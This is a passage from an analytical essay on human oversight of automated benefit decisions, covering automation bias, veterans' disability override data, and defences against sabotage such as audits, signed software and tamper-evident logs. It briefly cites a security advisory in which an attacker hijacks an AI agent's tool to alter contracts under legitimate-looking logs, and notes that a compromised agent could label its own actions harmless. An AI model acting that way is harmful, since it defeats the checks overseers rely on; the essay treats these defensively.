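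Language models pose the problem in a new form because they present their answers as fluent explanations, which makes the answers seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered 72 questions before and after discussing them with a language model. They scored 55 percent on their own, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 71 percent after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75 percent. Participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but when the model was wrong they still moved towards its answer, roughly half as far as when it was right, measured in log-odds (a standard scale for degrees of confidence).

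The participants had a low starting score and little independent knowledge to contribute. Their results are a reason not to use people who know little about a subject to check a model that performs better on it. This concern applies less to Berg, who has payslips that the software never received.

The medical evidence is mixed on both results and remedies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. So there is no general figure for *d* that an authority could use.

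### When people did correct the machine

The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County's risk tool for reports of child neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions that staff made while the tool was showing erroneous scores. By Green's account, staff were able to override many of the errors. They were deciding real cases and had other information about each call.

Judges often depart from algorithms as well. In one trial covered by *Man and machine*, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, so they were hardly rubber-stamping them, but this does not show that they improved on the tool. In a study of 62 judges, a subset outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that an average across reviewers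 can be misleading. An authority with ten reviewers may have two who improve its decisions and eight who worsen them, and it could find out which by rechecking a sample of each reviewer's cases.

### The veterans' ratings

Many override rates are available for benefit systems in use, but there is much less information about what those rates mean. The most quoted rate comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose software suggests how disabled a veteran is and therefore how much compensation is due. In 2014, staff overrode the software in less than 2 percent of 1.4 million rating decisions, according to Bailey, who cites the Wall Street Journal. The software was fast but could not detect when veterans were exaggerating, and it consistently awarded more than human raters had.

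VA disability raters had reasons not to override the program's proposed ratings. Managers wanted quick approvals, and the system flagged overrides to superiors. *WSJ Says New VA Disability Calculators Too Veteran Friendly* quotes a case from the Wall Street Journal's report in which a veteran had told a psychologist that he was able to work but preferred not to. The program used only the reported symptoms and proposed a 70 percent rating for post-traumatic stress disorder. The rater overrode it, denied the claim, and received an error call, a mark against the rater's work. The rater may have been wrong on the law, but colleagues who heard about the case would have learned that it was safer to agree with the program.

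Even so, the low rate does not show that the raters were failing, because nobody can tell what share of the errors they caught without knowing how often the software was wrong. They overrode it in 2 percent of 1.4 million cases, so they can have caught at most 28,000 errors. If the software was wrong in 1 percent of cases, it made 14,000 errors, and the raters could have caught them all. If it was wrong in 10 percent, it made 140,000 errors, and at least 112,000 went uncorrected.

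An error rate near zero is implausible for these ratings. *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (November 2014), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, described an agency struggling to make its staff's decisions more accurate and consistent across 57 regional offices. Given this and the pressure on raters, many errors probably got through, but this evidence doesn't show how many.

Ten years later, VA's inspector general looked at the overrides themselves. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff made about 50,800 between April and September 2024. The term covers changing the result of a calculator and also clicking past a warning, so some of these cases involve a machine checking a human. The reviewers took a sample of 244 and decided whether each override was warranted:

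| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sample | Estimated unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against an unnecessary re-examination | 660 | 137 | 480 (73%) |
| Warning against counting the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 4,700 (18%) |
| Warning about a possible extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | None |
| Calculator for the degree of disability | 12,600 | 24 | None |
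| Calculator for the date benefits start | 160 | 12 | None |

About nine in ten overrides were warranted, a better rate than most of the laboratory evidence would suggest. Staff did especially well when overriding the two calculators, one of which was already known to produce wrong dates. They did worst when dismissing warnings about their own work. In one case, a processor gave a veteran two ratings for pain in the same feet, causing an overpayment of about $3,700.

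The good result for the calculators is open to doubt. When the benefits agency reviewed overrides of the disability calculator in the 2025 fiscal year, it found only about 64 percent accurate. If that rate had applied to the inspector general's cases, a random sample of 24 would almost certainly have included a bad override, but it included none. The two reviews must have used different standards or covered different kinds of case.

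VA OIG sampled only overrides, so its results show how often staff were wrong to disagree with the system, but not how often they accepted a wrong result. Estimating *d* would require rechecking results that staff did not override.

Other figures don't show how well officials catch wrong outputs. VA processed 2,517,519 disability claims in the 2024 fiscal year, so the half-year's overrides come to roughly four for every hundred claims, but one claim can involve several overrides. VA (2025) put the accuracy of its claims decisions at more than 92 percent. That figure measures the combined result of software and staff, and doesn't separate software mistakes that officials missed from mistakes the officials made themselves.

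A smaller review of another VA tool, an automated system for blood-pressure claims, had more worrying results. When the department introduced the system in December 2021, it said that people would still make the final decisions. Fox News reported that reviewers found inaccurate decisions in 27 percent of the 60 claims they examined. With so few claims, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but human involvement had clearly not made the process reliable. A former rater told The War Horse that VA's decision-support tool was "really hit or miss". He said it let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error.

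The agency also missed a chance to learn from such corrections. In 2018 it made its quality teams responsible for reviewing overrides and giving staff feedback. It dropped the procedure in February 2019, partly because the lists were cumbersome and most overrides seemed correct, and removed the duty in July 2020. One regional office later had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. In 2014 staff had reason to fear that an override would count against them, and by 2024 they seldom heard whether their overrides had been right, so neither arrangement taught them when to disagree with the system.

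### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what oversight laws require of them. Giving officials the power to override is not enough, because they often use it badly. London police judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

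The usual ways of helping officials catch errors fall short. In several experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green's more important argument is that legislators who assume oversight works approve systems they would otherwise reject. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the errors and biases of a risk score but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the concerns that the court thought discretion had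 settled.

The same reasoning applies to laws that expect officials to override automated decisions often. If Berg has to correct a fraud model every day, the authority should improve the model or stop using it. Requiring him to keep correcting it makes the procedure look safe without fixing the model.

Oversight can also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In both cases, the people who chose the system could take credit for the technology and blame a human when it failed.

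Green's proposed written justification would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since better oversight cannot justify a system that violates people's rights. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. For a decision with little discretion and a well-tested program, such as Dahl's 240 euros, Green would let the program decide with little or no human involvement, because too much could make the result worse. For a hardship supplement and an unproven model, officials should decide without the model. If combining human judgment with an algorithm seems promising, the agency would test the combination in a laboratory, preferably with ordinary volunteers first and then with the officials who would use it. It could adopt the system only if people using it decided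 better than before, and would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

### How far the criticism reaches

Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the answer when making the decision, and a judge who overrides a score may have been pursuing an aim that the score leaves out. Dahl's correct wages, however, are on her payslips, so an official can check the figure without being better at forecasting than a machine. The results for the veterans' calculators, if they hold up, suggest that people can be good at correcting a tool whose faults they can see. The conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, though it may well be right about fraud scores.

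A defender of oversight can also blame reviewers' working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a matter of organisational design. It recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases that include known errors, suffer no career penalty for disagreeing, and see how confident the system is and what drove its result. The raters of 2014 lacked at least the protection from career penalties. Green accepts that better design may help but considers it an open question how much. One promising method is to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. Berg would then enter Dahl's income from her payslips before the screen showed him 4,000 euros. This takes longer, so a busy authority will be tempted to skip it.

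Human review should also be tested where officials decide without algorithms. A Stanford study of veterans' appeals examined a quality review programme in which people checked other people's decisions. Daniel Ho, a law professor who worked on the study, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the programme had "none of its intended effects to reduce errors". An agency that rejects an algorithm because nobody has shown that humans can oversee it may keep a human procedure that would fail the same test.

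*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises a different objection, that debates about oversight concentrate on the official and leave out the person whose case is being decided. Sending Dahl the figures before the decision would partly meet this objection, because she would probably spot the doubled wages more reliably than any reviewer. But she can't spot errors in a score if she doesn't know what it is based on.

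Green's demand for evidence still stands. Under the formula, review can make results worse, so requiring it without measuring *d* and *f* is risky. Testing is expensive for a small municipality, but suppliers could spread the cost among their customers, provided each authority also checked how its own staff behaved. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits, so a good result in the first month is little evidence of how well review will work in the third year.

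If Dahl's authority tests its officials with 400 trial claims at a realistic error rate of 5 percent, only 20 will contain errors. Finding eight of them would suggest a catch rate of 40 percent, but the true rate could be 20 points higher or lower. If the authority puts errors in half of the trial claims, it will get a more precise figure, but officials will soon notice how often the software fails and check more carefully than they would at work. It would be better to add a few invented claims with known errors to the ordinary queue each week, and stop them before any letter goes out. After a year, the authority would have a few hundred results from officials who did not know which claims were tests.

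## Whether human control protects against sabotage

Marit Dahl's housing authority could plant test claims to measure how often its officials catch ordinary mistakes. The results would be less informative about sabotage, because a saboteur can choose alterations that officials are likely to miss.

Arguments for human control tend not to address whether it protects against sabotage. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Cuéllar infers from reports that a foreign power used computer intrusions to try to affect an American election that agencies take a risk when they rely on computers for decisions. He encourages agencies to try methods that keep humans "in the loop", but does not claim that an official would detect an intrusion. Anyone who concludes from the risk of sabotage that a human must control each decision has to assume that officials would detect intrusions and that they are no easier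 to attack than the software.

### What Jonas Berg could notice

Suppose an intruder has lowered the income ceiling from 2,600 euros to 1,600, and Berg has to approve every result. He sees that the program has refused Dahl, whose income is 2,000 euros. Berg has applied the real ceiling for years, so he would probably find this odd, and after the tenth such refusal he would ask about it. He would be much less likely to notice if the program paid 57 percent of the excess rent instead of 60, because 228 euros looks as plausible as 240.

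Other signs appear only across many cases. If the authority normally refuses 4,000 of its 40,000 monthly claims, the lowered ceiling adds 6,000 refusals and raises the rate from 10 percent to 25. Berg might notice the change among the 560 or so claims he handles in a month. Someone monitoring total refusals would see it on the first day without opening a file, and a simple program could flag it.

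Complaints can also reveal a fault. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) describes how Revenue NSW, an Australian state agency, automated the collection of unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. After a series of complaints about the effect on people in financial difficulty, the agency changed the system to take account of hardship. Nobody had sabotaged the system, but victims of sabotage would also complain, though only after losing money.

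An attacker who controls more of the system can hide most of these signs from Berg. Suppose the attacker changes Dahl's income to 4,000 euros in the authority's database, alters the stored copy of the tax record to match and adds a false log entry showing that the figure came from the tax administration. Because the attacker wrote all three, Berg would find that they agree even if he had an hour to check them instead of fifteen minutes.

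*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation lets an agent manage purchasing. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's wide permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the organisation takes longer to discover the attack.

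### Evidence the attacker does not control

Election experts have worked on the same problem for longer. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) discusses touch-screen voting machines that stored votes only electronically. If anyone doubted the result, officials could only trust the software again. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system." He calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots that voters fill in and a scanner counts meet this condition because people can recount them by hand.

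Rivest tests a system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all of its software. The housing authority fails this test if Berg checks decisions only against the authority's own screens. It can pass if somebody compares the decisions with payslips the claimant kept or with figures obtained directly from the employer. This person need not be an official, because Rivest counts detection by anyone except the adversary, as long as it is likely enough.

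A letter that lists Dahl's income, her rent and the calculation gives her all she needs to check her own decision, though she could not check a fraud score that way. A voter is in a worse position, because she can check her own ballot but not how officials counted everybody else's.

Rivest also distinguishes systems that allow recovery from those that only reveal a problem. In a strongly software-independent system, officials can correct the outcome without rerunning the election. For the housing authority, this would mean keeping the original applications and evidence out of an intruder's reach, so that it could decide the claims again without asking 40,000 people to reapply.

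### How much a sample would find

Checking a random sample costs much less than reviewing every claim. Suppose an attacker has altered a share *p* of the decisions and an auditor draws *n* of them. Each draw misses the altered decisions with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* draws miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one altered decision is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

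Food inspectors use the same formula to decide how many samples they need to find a violation, as in the American food-safety inspectorate's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (FSIS, 2020).

An auditor who draws an altered decision must also recognise that it was altered. If we assume that auditors recognise 40 percent of the altered decisions they see, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* decisions falls from 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 1 − (1 − 0.4*p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of all decisions that were altered.

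| Share altered | Decisions sampled | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that the auditor also recognises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 33% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 70% |

Auditors who check a sample of 300 of the 40,000 claims are likely to find an attack that affects 400 claims, but unlikely to find one that affects 40. To find the smaller attack as reliably, they would have to check 3,000 claims, which would take 750 hours at fifteen minutes each.

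The last column is probably too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the auditor had an independent chance of spotting each altered claim. If all the alterations look alike, an auditor who misses the first will probably miss the others. An auditor who relies on the compromised screen may recognise none of them, however large the sample.

If the compromised system also draws the sample, the attacker can make it leave out the altered claims. Rivest similarly objects to testing voting machines during an election, because malicious code might receive a signal that it is in a test and behave correctly. The lottery software that Eddie Tipton altered passed its inspection and misbehaved on only a few days a year. An auditor should therefore choose real decisions after the authority has issued them, from a list of applications that it keeps outside the system.

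Many audits deliberately include more of the risky cases. In *HBAP module 6 approach and testing strategy*, the British Department for Work and Pensions tells the accountants who examine English housing-benefit claims to use a spread of cases that includes higher-risk ones. This makes sense for ordinary errors, which cluster in complicated cases. But a saboteur who knows the selection criteria can target simple claims, so part of the sample should be purely random.

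Sampling offers almost no protection to one targeted person. If somebody with access to the system wants to harm only Dahl, a sample of 300 has a 0.75 percent chance of including her claim. Case-by-case review has an advantage here, because Berg would at least open her file. If he had her payslips from a source the attacker could not reach, he might well catch the alteration. But reviewing everybody to protect her takes 10,000 hours a month, whereas sending her the figures before the decision would let her check them herself, and she knows them best.

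Even when Berg catches a false refusal, he may treat it as an ordinary mistake and simply correct it. Dahl gets her money, but the intruder's rule stays in place. The authority would learn of the attack only if somebody counted such corrections and asked why they had increased.

### People as a route of attack

Attackers often break into computer systems by deceiving people. In phishing, they trick somebody into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*, phishing accounted for 60 percent of the intrusions that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, observed in the year to June 2025, and software flaws accounted for 21 percent.

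The deception can also come through a known contact. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, describes attackers who took over partner organisations' e-mail accounts and used them to ask for passwords. In another case, attackers compromised a service provider that had access to an EU body's internal systems. CERT-EU also found that telephone deception and AI-generated imitations of real people became more common in 2025.

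These figures do not show that attackers often use such access to falsify decisions. According to ENISA (2026), public administration was the most targeted sector in the EU in 2025, with 32 percent of cases, but 82 percent of the recorded events in that sector were attacks that flood a service with traffic. Such an attack can keep Dahl from opening the authority's website, but it does not alter her decision.

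Requiring human review of every claim gives an attacker many more people to target. If 71 officials review claims and each has a 2 percent chance of giving away a password in a given year, the same formula used for sampling gives the chance that at least one does so as 1 − 0.98⁷¹, or about 76 percent. If only five people could change anything, the chance would be about 10 percent.

How much an attacker gains from a stolen password depends on its owner's powers. A thief with Berg's password could use a script to override thousands of results overnight, unless the system limited his account to, say, 40 a day. With that limit, the thief would need 150 days to issue 6,000 false refusals and would have to go unnoticed throughout. A thief with the password of someone who can change the rules without anyone else's approval could cause as many false refusals with a single change. An authority that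 adds reviewers should therefore limit how much each account can do and protect the few powerful accounts most carefully.

Officials may also be corrupt, as Harriette Walters was in Washington's tax office, or act under pressure. Someone might phone Berg, imitating the director's voice, and tell him to approve a batch. If officials can suspend the system, an attacker could also disrupt benefits without breaking in, by using a convincing false report of tampering to persuade an official to stop everyone's payments.

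### Protections and where they need a person

Other protections work at different points, and several of them need a person only occasionally.

| Protection | Where it needs a person | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval of changes | At every change to rules or thresholds | Two people acting together, or a second one who approves without reading |
| Signed software | To approve each version | Harmful code in the approved version |
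| Tamper-evident logs | To investigate when a check fails | False actions under a real user's name |
| Recalculation by a separate system | When the two results differ | False data that both programs read |
| Delay before irreversible effects | To examine whatever the system holds back | Small changes that cause no delay |
| Manual fallback | Throughout | Any alteration that nobody has noticed |

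A second person is most useful where one change affects every claim. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the American standards institute, last updated in August 2025, requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to selected parts of a system, under the entry *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. Both must be able to judge whether the change matches what the organisation agreed, and both are accountable for it. Organisations should consider rotating the task to make collusion harder.

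At the housing authority, this would mean nobody could lower the income ceiling alone. If two people each spent eight hours checking a new version, the authority would use 16 hours to protect 40,000 claims. *Kontrola systemów automatycznego decydowania stosowanych w postępowaniu administracyjnym*, a Polish doctoral thesis (Gontarz, 2024), gives a legal reason for putting control at this stage. Gontarz argues that the people who build a system in effect settle individual cases while building it, and that responsibility moves to those who design and commission it.

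Requiring two people can be dangerous in an emergency. G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces another entry in the catalogue, warns organisations to consider this risk where they must respond at once. One solution is to let one official stop the program or restore the last approved version, but require two officials to introduce anything new.

Signing software protects the authority against changes made after approval. The authority adds a cryptographic signature to the approved program, and its computers run a file only if it still matches the signature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want AI agents to prove that they are running unmodified code. The authority should sign the rules and thresholds too, because the income ceiling may be stored in a separate settings file. But as Rivest points out about voting machines, checking that a machine runs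 the certified version does not show that this version is free of errors. If a programmer had hidden code like Tipton's in the original program, it would be signed with the rest and pass the check.

Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide an attack. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. An intruder who could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate the codes, so the authority needs a copy somewhere the intruder cannot reach. The six agencies recommend that AI agents have no write access to logs and that a human approve any request to delete them. In their example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and also "clean up the firewall logs". Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST measure that requires two people to approve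 moving or deleting such records. If a thief uses Berg's password, however, even an intact log will show only that Berg's account refused Dahl.

Recalculation is the easiest way to catch the small cut from 60 percent to 57. A second program, written by other people and running on another network, could compute all 40,000 results from the original applications and fresh tax figures. It would find every payment that was 5 percent too low, while Berg would almost certainly miss them. He would only need to investigate the differences.

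Rivest doubts that running several voting systems side by side would solve the problem, because it is hard to get different vendors to supply them and people would still have to trust software. This objection is weaker for Dahl's benefit, since anybody can settle a disagreement between the programs by doing the calculation by hand. Independence is still hard to achieve in practice. Audit Scotland's *TGN HBS25 Housing benefit subsidy* describes a tool, run according to the software supplier's instructions, that compares the benefit councils have granted with the benefit they have paid. This comparison could reveal an intruder who had changed only the payments, but it gives less protection if the supplier is compromised.

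A delay gives people time to act on a warning, and the authority can limit it to cases where it matters. The six agencies want a human to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and they say designers or operators must decide which actions these are, because a compromised agent could otherwise classify its own actions as harmless. The housing authority could hold a payment to a newly changed bank account, or an entire monthly run if the share of refusals is far from normal. In the run with the lowered ceiling, 6,000 of the 10,000 refusals would be wrong, so two officials checking 50 refusals against the statute would find about 30 wrong ones in less than a day. Everyone else's money would arrive slightly late. Berg's time is much better spent on this than on approving each claim, because he knows that something is unusual and what to look for.

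An authority needs a manual fallback when it can no longer use or trust its systems. In October 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to plan how they would operate without computers, including how staff would communicate without work e-mail, and to keep the plans on paper or offline, according to BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. The agency's later guidance for organisations under attack starts with quick defensive measures, clear leadership and control of communications, and then covers a recovery programme, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports. People are essential to this work, and an authority that has let all its experienced officials go cannot replace them at short notice.

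For a fixed formula, then, the threat of sabotage is a good reason to have people control changes, investigate discrepancies and keep the service running, but not to have them approve every result. With a learning system, a second program cannot recompute the correct fraud score, because two models may reasonably give different scores even if nobody has tampered with either. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires such systems to be protected against data poisoning, but it does not give Berg a way to check one. An official who gathers separate evidence about the claim may be the only independent check available. To provide that check, Berg would have to investigate whether Dahl's rent receipts are genuine before he sees the score of 83, and the authority would have to be prepared to do without the score.

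### A forged refusal of Dahl's claim

Who would notice a forged refusal depends on how the attacker produced it. If the intruder lowered the ceiling for everyone, the authority could notice the jump in refusals or find the error through a second calculation, perhaps before any letters went out. If the intruder changed only Dahl's recorded income, she would probably be the first to notice, because the letter would list 4,000 euros and she earns 2,000. If the letter gave no figures, she might assume that she was not entitled to the benefit.

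If someone forged a refusal outside the authority's system, it would not appear in the authority's records, so Berg would discover the forgery as soon as Dahl telephoned. Dahl would have to get the number from a reliable source, since the forger could print a false one on the letter. Paper letters help a little, because they leave evidence outside the database. British councils still post housing-benefit letters, and DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 8/2026 lite* (2026) requires councils that use a special type of envelope for these letters to check and audit their outgoing mail. Such an audit could reveal an unexpected batch of refusals, but not a letter that a forger posted elsewhere.

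Routine reviews of people who already receive a benefit would not find Dahl. Councils that take part in DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025) review existing cases. This may uncover invented claimants, but it leaves out people the council refused. A council can also be excused from taking part because of a cyberattack, when it has more urgent work but also more reason than usual to doubt its records.

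The legal remedy would probably also depend on the source of the refusal. A refusal that the authority's own system issued after tampering looks like a defective decision of the authority, which the authority could replace or a court could annul. A letter from an outside forger was never the authority's decision, so Dahl's claim would still be pending. Dahl cannot tell which she has received, so she should object within three weeks. The authority should not hold a missed deadline against anyone whose refusal came from an attack.

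The authority should also not wait for objections. The NSW Ombudsman suggests that individual complaints and court cases may be too slow for faults that affect many people, and that outside experts may need to test and audit systems continually. This suggestion is about biased algorithms, but it applies equally to 6,000 forged refusals. Once the authority has closed off the intruder's access and kept a copy of the altered system as evidence, it can restore the last approved rules, obtain fresh income figures and recalculate every claim since the first suspicious change. It would then send Dahl a new decision granting her 240 euros a month from the original date. Berg would be most useful at this stage for claims where the two sets of records still disagreed.
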